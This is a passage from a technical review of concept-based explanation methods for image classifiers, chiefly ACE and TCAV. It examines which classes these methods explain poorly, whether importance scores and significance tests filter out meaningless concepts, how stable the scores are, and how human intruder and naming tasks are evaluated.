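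Classes such as "non-cancerous" and "no defect" are defined by the absence of a feature, and ACE can only extract features that are present in an image. It will still return groups of image segments showing healthy tissue or undamaged metal, and only the importance scores can show that the network doesn't use them.

In 2022, Sauter and colleagues used their skin-tissue networks to examine a class defined by missing features. Pathologists recognise squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, by up to seven visual criteria, all of which are signs of cancer rather than of health. A sound network should therefore recognise "non-cancerous" tissue by the absence of cancerous features.

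Sauter and colleagues compared networks trained on ordinary data with networks trained on distorted data. For squamous cell carcinoma, all the significant concepts of the ordinary network counted towards "cancerous". When they halved the probability of drawing a tumour tile during training, only one of five significant concepts counted towards "cancerous" and the other four towards "non-cancerous". For basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, the ordinary network had four significant concepts for cancer and one for healthy tissue. A network trained without slides that contained reticular dermis, a deep layer of the skin, had one concept for cancer and five for healthy tissue.

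An almost empty explanation of "non-cancerous" thus indicated that the network worked as it should, while a full one indicated a problem. A user who asks only about the healthy class could easily take the short list for a failed extraction and the long one, with its clear pictures of collagen, for a good result. Sauter and colleagues argue that ACE still conveys this kind of decision better than saliency maps do. Their bar charts made the lack of concepts for healthy tissue easy to see, while the saliency maps of healthy tiles only highlighted the edges of the image.

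The evidence is weak. Each comparison involved one network per condition, and the test set for squamous cell carcinoma probably contained only ten images, one sixth of the 60 available slides. The ordinary network in that comparison had a balanced accuracy of only 75%. The reasoning behind the result is more persuasive than the numbers, and it should apply to any class that the training labels define by what it lacks.

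Borrowing concepts from the opposite class can make the explanation of such a class more useful. If TCAV shows that moving healthy images towards "dense cancerous nuclei" lowers the score for "non-cancerous", the user learns that the classification depends on whether those nuclei are present, which a list of healthy textures would not show.

Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, applied ACE to an Inception-V3 network trained on PlantVillage, a collection of about 54,000 leaf photographs in 38 classes. For several classes of healthy leaves, the most important concepts were patches of leaf with distinctive veins. Amara et al. regard this as a good sign, because experts use veins to identify plants.

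The main example, healthy blueberry, is the only blueberry class in the collection. The network can identify it by species alone, so veins may be enough. To identify a healthy apple leaf, the network also has to distinguish it from leaves with three apple diseases. Veins could show that the leaf comes from an apple tree, but not that it is healthy. When a class is defined by both a species and the absence of disease, the concepts may represent the species well but not the absence of disease.

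### Classes that depend on position

Sauter and colleagues based their experiments on an earlier study of saliency maps, but left out the experiment in which each tile's label depended on the tissue at its centre. ACE shows cropped segments, so a user cannot see where in the tile they came from. Sauter and colleagues therefore concluded that ACE could not reveal that a model relied on the centre, and they recommend saliency maps for such cases.

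ACE may mislead users about classes that depend on where a concept appears in the image. Suppose a network classifies a tile as cancerous only if there are tumour cells in the middle. ACE may find a good concept of tumour cells and give it a high score, but the user would wrongly conclude that tumour cells anywhere in the tile count. The concept is sound, but the explanation leaves out the cells' position, which no cropped segment can show. This argument is strong, but it is based on how ACE works and was not confirmed by an experiment.

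In another experiment, Sauter and colleagues planted a red square in images. ACE revealed the square, but its examples left the same gap on a smaller scale, since they could not show whether the network would have reacted to a red square in another corner.

Showing each segment inside its original image solves part of the problem. Ghorbani and colleagues do this in their figures, placing every example above its source photograph. Sauter and colleagues agree that such a display is possible in principle but note that someone would have to adapt it for this purpose. Even then, ACE clusters enlarged segments that no longer contain their original positions, so it cannot separate central tumour cells from those near the edge. Moving the same patch around an image and recording the class score would test more directly whether position affects the score.

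### Classes that only experts can interpret

Whether a concept is meaningful can depend on the viewer's expertise. After Sauter and colleagues evened out the colours, their melanoma network reached a balanced accuracy of 94.3%, and ACE returned one concept for melanoma and one for the other skin cancers. Both concepts showed cell nuclei of roughly the same size, shape and colour and differed mainly in the surrounding tissue, so someone without training in pathology would see two sets of similar dots.

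Judging whether the network should rely on that difference takes even more expertise. The cells in the surrounding tissue resembled lymphocytes, immune cells that often gather around tumours. Lymphocytes can appear in both melanoma and other skin cancers, so they may be a poor way to tell them apart. Sauter and colleagues, three of whom work in a dermatology department, noticed the ambiguity and declined to make a final judgement.

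The researchers had expected concepts to be more intuitive than saliency maps, as earlier work had claimed, but they found that some of ACE's explanations were not, especially the bar charts of TCAV scores. The charts for the two distorted networks looked so similar that the researchers could not have used them to tell which distortion was present. They point out that earlier studies used concepts anyone can understand, such as "red" and "striped", while the concepts and classes in pathology are more complex.

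This was their own impression, which they did not test with users. Still, the same group of segments could plausibly be informative to pathologists but not to patients. For a specialised class, it makes sense to decide who will read the explanation before judging whether its concepts have failed.

Interpreting everyday images can still require expertise. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue, surely rightly, that experts and laypeople recognise a crack equally well. Anyone can also recognise a yellow line on a casting, but it took someone who knew about the two moulds to explain why the line was there.

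### Natural images that depend on shape or arrangement

ACE breaks an object into parts and discards how the parts fit together. This should matter little for a class such as "zebra", since stripes are distinctive wherever they appear. It may matter more for "carousel", which ACE separated into lights, poles and seats. People can name all of these parts, but none of them looks like a carousel on its own.

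In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether Inception-V3 could recognize a class from scattered parts, using collages of the class's top-ranked concepts, such as basketball jerseys on a blank background. They made 100 collages for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The network classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 of the classes, including zebra and ocean liner, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Both results are far above the rate for random guessing, which should be 0.1% with 1,000 possible classes, although the paper gives it as 0.001%.

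The remaining classes, a little under half, scored 40% or less. These classes matter most for predicting failures, but the paper does not name them, and its figures show only collages that the network classified correctly.

A low score would not in any case prove that a class depends on arrangement. At least four other explanations are possible:

- the four concepts leave out something else that the network needs;
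- the concepts are poor and do not represent the class;
- the blank background, the artificial edges or the size of the pieces confuses the network;
- a very similar class fits the same pieces equally well.

A low score is even weaker evidence about whether people understand the concepts. They might immediately name every part of a carousel even when the network fails to recognise the collage. People may also be unable to name the concepts when the score is high.

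Ghorbani and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would make the test more informative. The first is to paste the same segments at their original positions and sizes. If the network then recognises the class, the low score came from scattering or resizing the segments, and varying position and size separately would show which. The second is to make collages from random segments of the class. If the network recognises these as well as it recognises collages of the chosen concepts, even a high score is little evidence that the extraction worked well.

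Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, ran a similar test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using their own factorisation method. For each class, they extracted six concepts from up to 60 images that the network assigned to that class. They then searched the 50,000 validation images for the crop most similar to each concept, stacked the six crops in a column and checked whether the network predicted the class.

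The test succeeded for 941 classes when the concepts came from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 network, but for only 563 when they came from an earlier layer. Herdt and Otero Baguer advise caution in trusting the explanations of the 437 classes that failed with the earlier layer. The crops were 74 pixels wide for the last layer and 32 for the earlier one, so crop size may account for some of the difference.

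A crop from a picture of a basketball might show enough of the ball for the network to recognise the class, whatever concept the crop represents. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore repeated the test using only crops from images that the network assigned to other classes. The test now succeeded for 710 classes with the last layer and for 300 with the earlier one. For example, the network recognised "basketball" in a column of crops from images that it had classified as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. So for most classes, this network needs only a few local features, without the rest of the object. Strong dependence on overall shape therefore looks less common than the 2019 results might suggest, although the two tests use different networks, concepts and pass marks.

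The results also varied between networks. A ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input passed for 728 classes and failed for 272, again with the last layer and crops from any image. The ordinary ResNet-50 failed for 59, so at least 213 classes passed with the ordinary network but failed with the robust one. A list of risky classes compiled for one network may therefore be unreliable for another.

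#### Classes with close neighbours

Herdt and Otero Baguer describe a failure with "Alaskan Malamute", a breed of sled dog. Their six crops for this class gave it an average score of only 0.14, lower than "Eskimo dog" at 0.37 and "Siberian husky" at 0.16. They say the explanation showed a more generic dog and looked almost identical to the one for the husky.

Each concept may well be coherent and recognisable as part of a dog, but together they fail to explain the class because they omit whatever separates a malamute from a husky. When Herdt and Otero Baguer instead extracted concepts that distinguish the malamute from the husky, the malamute's score rose to 0.50. This is a single case, but the reasoning extends to other sets of similar classes, such as bird species or car models. A user can look for the problem by comparing the concepts of the two most easily confused classes.

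#### Nature scenes and abstract features

Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that nature scenes contain fewer concepts than city scenes, though they do not compare the two. If they are right, using a fixed 25 clusters would tend to split the sea or the sky into several near-duplicates, like the three ocean surfaces.

More recent averages don't suggest that scenes are generally much harder. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) ran three earlier factorisation methods on 500 ImageNet classes and 364 classes from Places365, a scene photograph dataset. They measured how far the network's performance fell when they removed the most important concepts. Two of the methods did slightly better on scenes, and one did slightly worse. When they added concepts instead, all three did slightly worse on scenes, by two to five percentage points. The two datasets used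 different networks, and the scores measure the effect on predictions, not whether people recognise the concepts. The averages also mix nature scenes with buildings and streets, so duplicates in pictures of the sea could go unnoticed.

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE can only find concepts that consist of groups of pixels, and they expect more complex and abstract concepts to be difficult to extract. The number of objects, a symmetry, or the fact that one thing stands behind another doesn't correspond to a particular patch of the image. If a class depends on such a property, better segmentation won't help ACE find it.

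### Few images, or images that vary a lot

ACE usually works with 50 images of a class, and many specialised datasets have fewer. It gave far worse results on the metal nuts and the leather, with 22 and 19 images, than on the concrete, with 20,000. This could be because there were fewer images or because the marks on the nuts and leather were smaller than the cracks in the concrete, and nobody has tested the two separately. Running ACE on 20 photographs of cracked concrete, and then on 50, would be an easy way to test the effect of the number of images.

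The mechanism by which few and varied images could cause trouble is at least clear. Suppose the marks on the 22 nuts are red, blue and black in about equal numbers, so that seven nuts have a red one. Each red mark fills three segments, one per resolution, and K-means puts all 21 segments into one cluster. Seven images are more than a quarter of 22, so ACE would keep the cluster if it had more than 22 segments, but it has only 21 and ACE discards it. ACE may discard the blue and black marks too, even though every image in the class has a mark.

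Small clusters also weaken the importance scores. In one run on the metal nuts, half the concepts either had too few examples for the test or did not reach statistical significance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, warns that TCAV's reliability depends heavily on the quality, quantity and diversity of the examples.

Poor accuracy on a class is also a warning sign. Amara and colleagues' network classified 95% of the test images correctly, but it recognised only 74% of the leaves with apple scab and 59% of the tomato leaves with early blight. For the classes with the lowest recall, the most important concepts showed mostly the background. They suspect that the network had failed to learn the symptoms of these diseases, either because there were too few images or because the symptoms were visually complex.

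The evidence that ACE extracts more background concepts for classes with low recall consists of examples without counts, so we can't tell how much more common these concepts are in those classes than in the others. Shadows on the background also appeared among the concepts for black rot and for healthy tomato and blueberry leaves. The extraction may also have worked correctly. The photographs of apple scab shared a light purple background, and if the network relied on that colour, purple patches would be an accurate explanation. Pasting the leaves onto other backgrounds would show whether the predictions depend on it. Still, recall for each class is usually available before running ACE, and a low value is a good reason to examine that class first.

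### What recent averages hide

Newer studies cover more classes but seldom report which ones had poor results. *ConEx* (2026) is typical. In its user study, people rated sets of concepts from ten random ImageNet classes on a scale of 1 to 10. The average ratings were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts matched the class. Averages like these could hide a class with poor concepts, since nine classes scoring 9 and one scoring 2 would also average 8.3.

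Akash and colleagues covered far more classes, 864 in all, but again reported averages for each dataset. They left out one scene category because the network never classified it correctly. That makes sense when measuring how well an explanation preserves a correct prediction, but a user would particularly want an explanation for a category like that. *FACE* names two specific classes, "Church" and "Train", on which *CRAFT* did badly with one small network.

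Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Akash and colleagues also tried their method on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. Removing the most important concepts hardly affected its predictions (a score of 0.02, compared with 0.90 for the convolutional network on ImageNet), and the concepts' locations in the images were vague. This suggests a problem with the architecture or with how the method fits it, but does not show whether particular classes contribute. The properties below are therefore reasons to check a class, especially when the network is a transformer, rather than predictions that its concepts will be uninformative.

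| Property of the class | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The telling feature is small | No concept shows it, or it is buried in larger segments | Fairly strong: repeated runs on three architectures by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method |
| Size separates it from another class | Features of different sizes end up in one concept | Limited: one set of castings, supported by how ACE enlarges segments |
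| Something is absent | Few important concepts, or irrelevant ones | Limited: two pairs of networks tested by Sauter and colleagues |
| Position matters | The concept is recognisable but its location is missing | A strong argument by Sauter and colleagues, without an experiment |
| The images need expert knowledge | Users cannot tell what the examples show or whether it should count | The impression of Sauter and colleagues, without a user test |
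| Shape or arrangement matters | Recognisable parts that do not add up to the class | Indirect: collages by Ghorbani and colleagues, who do not name the low-scoring classes |
| Another class looks very similar | Concepts that fit both classes | One detailed case from Herdt and Otero Baguer |
| The scene contains few distinct things | Several versions of the same concept | A suggestion by Ghorbani and colleagues; later averages show no large disadvantage for scenes |
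| There are few images, or they vary a lot | The filter discards small clusters, or the scores are unreliable | Suggestive: the smallest datasets did worst, but their features were also small |
| The network often misclassifies it | Concepts that show mostly background | Examples from Amara and colleagues, without counts |

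## Whether importance scores screen out meaningless concepts

ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, but in the 100 classes that Ghorbani and colleagues tried in 2019, none of them ranked among the five most important. If this holds generally, anyone who reads only the five concepts with the highest TCAV scores won't see incoherent ones.

Importance scores might plausibly screen out meaningless concepts. Segments with nothing in common don't share a direction in activation space, so the vector that TCAV computes for them depends mostly on the random images it compares them with. A step along that vector should raise the class score for some images and lower it for others, which would keep the concept out of the top ranks. Ghorbani and colleagues show examples of inconsistent concepts with low TCAV scores.

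### Removing and adding the top five concepts

To check that high-scoring concepts matter to the network, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the same 100 classes. They segmented each image and assigned every segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They then removed concepts in order of importance to find the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong, and added concepts in the same order to find the smallest set that is enough for a correct prediction.

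Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Adding the top five brought it "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means about four fifths of that accuracy. For comparison, both tests were repeated with the concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance.

This is good evidence that the top concepts together contain what the network needs, at least on average. It doesn't show that the concepts mean anything to people, because nobody looked at them during the test. A muddled group of segments would also pass if it covered enough of the object. Every segment is assigned to a concept, so if ten concepts survive the filter and each covers a tenth of the picture, removing five deletes half the picture. The random order is a fair control only if high-ranking and low-ranking concepts cover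 similar areas.

The averages are also a poor guide to single classes. A thousand images from 100 classes is ten per class. If the correctly classified images were spread evenly across classes, the overall figure could exceed 80% even if removing the top five concepts had no effect in almost 20 classes.

The claim that no incoherent concept reached the top five rests on the researchers' own judgement of coherence, for one network. They found no such case in a random 100 classes, but at the usual 95% confidence level, nearly 30 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could still have an incoherent concept in their top five. The claim also doesn't cover duplicate or missing concepts. The three ocean surfaces all scored high, so a high score does not rule out a duplicate, and a feature that the extraction missed has no score.

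Filtering by rank also works least well for classes with few good concepts, where users need it most. A direction unrelated to the class should score about 0.5, not 0, so it ranks above every concept that counts against the class. A meaningless concept at 0.5 stays well out of the top five if ten concepts of the class score above 0.8, but it may come third if only two do.

### Crack concepts that scored near zero

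The cracked concrete class shows that importance scores can be badly wrong. In their three example runs of ACE in 2023, Posada-Moreno and colleagues found that over 48% of the concepts scored 0.0, 70% scored below 0.1, and the highest score was 0.61. Most of the concepts that showed cracks, the feature that distinguishes the class, scored close to 0.0. SPACE returned a single concept in each of its two runs, and both concepts showed cracks and scored 1.0.

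Discarding ACE's low-scoring concepts would have removed most of the cracks. Looking at the top-scoring concepts would have worked better, since they showed cracks in two runs, though not in the run with 200 segments per image. A meaningless concept with a neutral score of 0.5 would have outranked at least 70% of ACE's concepts.

The results for the metal castings had a similar problem. In two of the three ACE runs, the three highest-scoring concepts included pieces of background or plain metal. In the third, ACE gave high scores to segments that covered so much of the part that nobody could tell which detail mattered.

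Posada-Moreno and colleagues take a score near 0.0 to mean that the concept works against the prediction "cracked". However, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so a concept with no effect on any image gets 0.0, just like one that lowers the class score every time. Recording the sizes of the sensitivities would show which happened here.

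#### Comparing padded segments with whole images

Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the mismatch between ACE's padded, enlarged segments and the whole photographs that TCAV compares them with. The resulting vector may partly represent the padding, the outlines or the blur from enlargement instead of the concept.

A small example shows how grey padding could make cracks appear to count against the class "cracked". Suppose a layer had only two activations, one for cracks and one for grey padding. The padded crack segments differ from whole photographs in both, so the concept activation vector might be (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the score for "cracked" rises with the crack activation and falls twice as fast with the padding activation, giving a gradient of (1, −2). The sensitivity is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. If the sensitivity is negative for every image, the TCAV score is 0.0. If the random examples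 had the same padding, the vector would be (1, 0), the sensitivity would be +1, and the TCAV score would be 1.0.

SPACE avoids the mismatch by cropping its random patches from images of other classes and tiling them in the same way as the concept's examples. The mismatch could also explain the results for the skin-tissue networks, where grey padding led to scores for the wrong class. But SPACE also cuts and clusters the images differently, so its better scores may have another cause. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same mismatched comparison on Inception-V3, and their top concepts still passed the removal test. The harm from the mismatch probably depends on how the network reacts to padding.

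Anyone who has run ACE can test this without extracting the concepts again, by scoring the same concepts against random segments from other classes, padded and enlarged in the same way. If the crack concepts now score high, the original comparison was the problem. One can also treat padded segments from other classes as a concept and score them against whole photographs. If they also score 0.0, the padding alone is enough to produce such a score.

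### What the significance test rules out

Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test that checks whether a concept's average TCAV score, taken over many sets of random images, differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version in which a t-test compares that average with the average score of vectors that separate one random set from another, rather than with 0.5. If the difference is significant at the 0.01 level, the concept counts as "meaningful".

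"Meaningful" has a narrower sense here than in the ACE paper. The test shows only that steps towards these examples affect the class score differently from steps in a random direction, not that people can see what the examples have in common. Every run uses the same examples, so anything they share, including grey padding, will have a consistent effect. A user can reduce the risk from padding by padding the random examples as well.

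Whether a concept passes the significance test also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a concept's TCAV score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the user tests whether its average differs from 0.5. With 20 runs, the average has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 0.01 level, but with the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically use, 0.512 is enough. Almost any concept will pass with enough runs, so the average score and its spread are more informative than the p-value.

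Then there is the number of concepts. Suppose ACE extracts 25 clusters for each of 100 classes, keeps them all, and none of them matters to the network. At the 0.01 level, each has a 1% chance of passing anyway:

25 × 100 × 0.01 = 25 false positives

About half of these would appear to support their class and the rest to count against it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive for a single class is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

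The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divide by two, which would still leave 12 or 13 false positives in this example. Dividing by all 2,500 tests gives a level of 0.000004 and keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study below 1%.

For someone who reads only the top concepts, false positives due to chance are probably less of a danger than effects of the padding. A chance false positive usually scores close to 0.5, so it reaches the top five only in a class with few strong concepts. Padding can produce extreme scores in every run, and correcting for the number of tests won't remove this effect.

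#### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of unimportant concepts among those selected. Their method applies to classifiers that first compute a set of concepts and then predict the class from them with a linear model. For each concept, it generates a "knockoff", an artificial copy that relates to the other concepts as the original does but contains no extra information about the class. The linear model receives both, and a concept's statistic W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

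An unimportant concept is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the losses give an estimate of how many wins are due to chance. The method selects all concepts with W at or above the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of concepts with W ≤ −t) / (number of concepts with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate that the user accepts. If 30 concepts reach the threshold and two lose by at least as much, the ratio is 3/30 = 0.1.

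Even with no losses, the ratio can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of selected concepts. At q = 0.1, the method therefore has to select at least ten concepts or none, which is a coarse choice for a class with 25 concepts.

Xu and colleagues found that the method still selected more than 80% of concepts when these were learned in standard ways. They explain that nearly every learned concept depends on the class to some degree. They had to add a penalty during training to make the classifier rely on fewer concepts, which someone explaining a finished network cannot do. Their result suggests that significance alone will seldom shorten a list of concepts much.

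#### Accurate vectors that represent something else

Another common check is how accurately the linear classifier separates the concept's examples from random ones. High accuracy is reassuring only if the classifier uses the intended feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary concept vectors with deliberately misaligned ones, which are trained to detect features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary to it. It concludes that ordinary vectors often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features. ACE's padding is an obvious candidate for such a feature, since every concept example has it.

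### How stable the scores are

TCAV scores can change considerably when only the random images change. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which would lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. They trained vectors with 10 to 300 random examples each for several kinds of network, including vision transformers. The variance of the vectors was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as examples were added.

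They attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a tiny change in the vector can change whether such an image counts toward the score. The errors don't cancel out, because all images share the same vector. Suppose a concept has no real effect, and one vector happens to give each of 50 images a sensitivity of +0.001. The TCAV score is then 1.0. If the next vector gives each image −0.001, the score is 0.0. An unimportant concept can therefore reach the top of the list in a single run.

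Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among many runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues (2026) dispute this advice. They would use all the images to train one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

score = average over the images of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here S(x) is the sensitivity for image x, and τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) across different choices of random images. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 0.5, large positive values into nearly 1 and large negative values into nearly 0. If every sensitivity is positive but only a tenth of its standard deviation, the ordinary TCAV score is 1.0 but the gradual score is Φ(0.1), or 0.54. Under the gradual score's assumptions, each term is the probability that the concept's true effect on that image is positive.

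A variant of this score has the same expected value as the average over many runs, with roughly a third less variance according to their calculations for a single image, which assume normally distributed errors. Until others have tested the method more widely, averaging over many runs is a reasonable default. The sensitivities are worth keeping because they show whether an extreme score comes from large or tiny effects.

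Both studies use concepts defined by people and examine randomness in the comparison images. ACE adds randomness through its choice of discovery images and the starting centres of K-means. Repeating only the TCAV step therefore underestimates how much an ACE explanation could change.

#### Taking uncertainty into account

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) tried to build uncertainty into the importance score itself. Their method, U-ACE, is not a version of ACE. The user lists concepts in words, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, estimates how strongly each concept applies to each image. U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from these estimates and shrinks the weights of concepts whose estimates are uncertain.

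In a simplified setting, a concept's importance is approximately

importance = u·w / (u·u + λσ²)

where u is the concept's average direction, w is the direction that determines the output, σ² is the uncertainty about the concept's direction and λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Suppose u·w is 0.5 and u·u is 1. A concept with no uncertainty gets an importance of 0.5. If λσ² is 4, the importance falls to 0.1. Without this correction, Piratla and colleagues show, the chance that the only relevant concept ranks first falls exponentially as irrelevant ones join the list. Their proof concerns linear models, not TCAV, but it is a reason for caution about extracting large numbers of clusters.

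The concept rankings for a scene classifier changed when they were computed from a different image collection. With TCAV, important concepts moved by an average of 41% of the length of the list, compared with 19% for U-ACE. Concepts that people had labelled by hand also moved by 41%, so real differences between the collections may explain much of the change under TCAV.

U-ACE ranked a known incidental feature among its top ten concepts for 25 of 40 ImageNet classes, and among its top 50 for 36. Piratla and colleagues did not test it with users. It can't score a cluster that nobody can name, because it requires a word for every concept. Its principle still applies to ACE, where a high score with a wide margin of error should not rank above a slightly lower score that hardly varies.

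### High-scoring concepts that nobody can name

If a concept scores 0.95 in every run but people can't say what its examples have in common, it could be an extraction error or a real feature that people don't see as one thing. The unrecognisable melanoma concept was apparently a feature of this kind, produced by differences in staining and scanning. The score is the same in both cases, so the user has to change the extraction and the images to tell which it is.

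The easiest check is to repeat the clustering, first with new starting centres and then with 50 other images, as suggested for the ocean surfaces. If the group does not reappear, it was an accident of the clustering or the sample.

Users can test whether a concept comes from the photographs or the segmentation by changing the segment size, using square patches or choosing a different padding colour. These changes alter the outlines but not the photographs. Because the segments will differ, users can compare which areas of the original images the concept covers before and after each change. If it covers much the same areas, the pattern is in the photographs. If it disappears under square patches or new padding, the outlines or the padding probably created it. If it disappears only when the segment size changes, the feature may be too large or too small for the other sizes.

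A concept is more credible if it reappears in a neighbouring layer, but it may still be real if it doesn't, because layers differ in what they represent. Wenkmann and Garreau cite *Explaining Explainability* for the finding that even a clearly named concept has different directions in different layers.

To test a concept, the user covers its regions in images not used for the extraction and records the class score, then covers equally large regions elsewhere in the same images as a control. If covering the concept's regions changes the prediction in 30 of 50 images and covering the control regions changes it in 28, the concept explains almost nothing. If the figures are 30 and 5, the network uses something in the concept's regions. It is best to repeat the test with a blurred or realistic fill, since a grey patch may itself disturb the network.

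A concept found by ACE can be checked with a factorisation method or SPACE, which have different weaknesses and so are unlikely to make the same error. If the second method returns a concept covering the same areas, that is strong support for the original. If it splits those areas between two concepts that people can name, ACE had merged two real features. If it finds nothing similar, the result is inconclusive, because a method can miss a real feature. In the castings, for example, SPACE found pinholes that ACE had missed entirely.

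The most informative results are those from repeating the extraction and from removing the regions:

| When the user repeats the extraction | When the user removes the regions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The group falls apart | The prediction changes no more than with the control | An extraction error |
| The group falls apart | The prediction changes much more | The regions matter, but ACE grouped them wrongly |
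| The group returns | The prediction changes no more than with the control | The network represents the pattern but does not need it, or other regions contain the same information |
| The group returns | The prediction changes much more | A real feature that people do not see as one thing |

To distinguish the two possibilities in the third row, the user can remove the concept together with each of the other important concepts in turn. If the prediction changes only when both concepts in a pair are removed, either one is enough to maintain the prediction.

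A concept in the last row is worth investigating further, because it may still be possible to name it. One way to investigate is to change one property of the regions at a time, such as by removing the colour, blurring the fine texture or rearranging the parts, and check which change affects the class score as much as removing the regions did. If removing the colour does, the network relies on colour, even if the differences are too slight for people to notice.

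## Testing with people whether a class's concepts make sense

Researchers ask people directly whether they recognise anything in a concept's examples, because importance scores and removal tests don't show this. They mostly use three short tasks, one for coherency and two for meaningfulness.

### Three tasks and ACE's results

In an intruder test, the participant sees several images, all but one from the same concept, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 for lists of words, according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). *Automating interpretability* (Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim, 2019), an early version of the ACE paper, applied it to image segments. Thirty participants answered 34 questions with six images each. The first four questions were practice, and of the other 30, half used concepts from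 ACE and half used concepts that people had labelled by hand.

The published paper adds two tasks, again with about 30 participants and 15 scored questions. Participants saw two groups of segments, one from a concept and one picked at random from images of the same class, and chose the more meaningful group. They then described the chosen group in one word, and the researchers counted how many people used the same word.

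| Task | Result for ACE | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder among six images | 99% correct (97% for hand-labelled concepts) | 17% |
| Choose the concept over random segments | 95.6% correct | 50% |
| Describe the concept in one word | 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym; 77% used one of the two most frequent | – |

In the intruder test, participants got 14.9 of 15 questions right on average, or about three mistakes in 450 answers. Nearly everyone found the intruder for every concept tested.

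The naming result is weaker. In their reply to reviewers, which NeurIPS released, the researchers report that pairs of participants gave the same answer to an average of only 5.8 of the 15 questions, or 39%. The reply also gives the 56% figure without mentioning synonyms, so it is unclear how strictly they counted matching answers. They give "bike", "wheel" and "motorbike" as examples of possible answers. People who write "bike" and "wheel" may be looking at the same thing, but they disagree about whether the classifier responds to the whole or to a part.

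### Why good averages do not clear every class

Fifteen concepts can come from at most 15 of the 100 classes, so at least 85 classes had no concept in the intruder test. Suppose one in ten of ACE's concepts were bad. The chance that a random sample of 15 contains none of them is

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. Conversely, 15 good concepts out of 15 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate f for which (1 − f)¹⁵ is at least 0.05. The highest such rate is about 18%.

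Bad concepts are unlikely to be spread evenly across classes. If every class had ten concepts, a failure rate of 18% could mean that 30 of the 100 classes were failing, with six bad concepts each, while the other 70 had none.

An average can also hide a bad concept among the 15 that people did see. In the second task, people gave 95.6% correct answers out of 450, so about 20 were wrong. If all 20 concerned the same concept, only 10 of 30 people preferred it to random segments, fewer than the 15 expected from guessing. The 56% average for naming could likewise come from five concepts with 90% agreement and ten with 39%.

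The sampling arithmetic assumes that the 15 concepts were a random sample. Ghorbani and colleagues describe them as randomly chosen in the early version of their paper, but don't say whether they drew from all the surviving concepts or only the highest-scoring ones. They also don't say where the intruders came from. One reviewer found the paper's description of the human experiments very hard to follow.

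None of the three tasks can reveal a missing feature. For example, an explanation of "cracked concrete" containing only patches of plain concrete would do well on the intruder and naming tasks.

### How the intruder's origin sets the difficulty

Suppose a cluster for "zebra" mixes stripes, grass and sky. If the intruder is the door of a police van, participants will find it easily because the other five images all look like parts of a savannah, so the cluster passes even though it is incoherent. If the intruder comes from another zebra concept, such as tree bark, participants can find it only if the cluster has a theme of its own. Intruders from the same class therefore test whether people can tell the class's concepts apart, which users of the explanation need to do.

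*CRAFT* used this harder version, with five image crops per question. Machine-learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, where guessing gives 20%. If participants who couldn't see the answer guessed at random, the share who did see it was

(0.61 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.51

for laypeople and 0.63 for experts. The gap between these results and ACE's 99% has several possible causes, since the extraction methods, the images and the participants all differed. But an intruder score is hard to interpret unless the researchers report where the intruders came from.

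Same-class intruders also reveal duplicate concepts. If ACE returns wavy and calm ocean as two concepts, people will often miss a calm patch among wavy ones. Recording which concept each intruder came from helps distinguish duplicates from a mixed cluster. If participants miss only the intruders from one concept, that concept and the one being tested are probably duplicates, but if they miss intruders from every concept, the cluster being tested is probably mixed.

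#### Scores above chance without a concept

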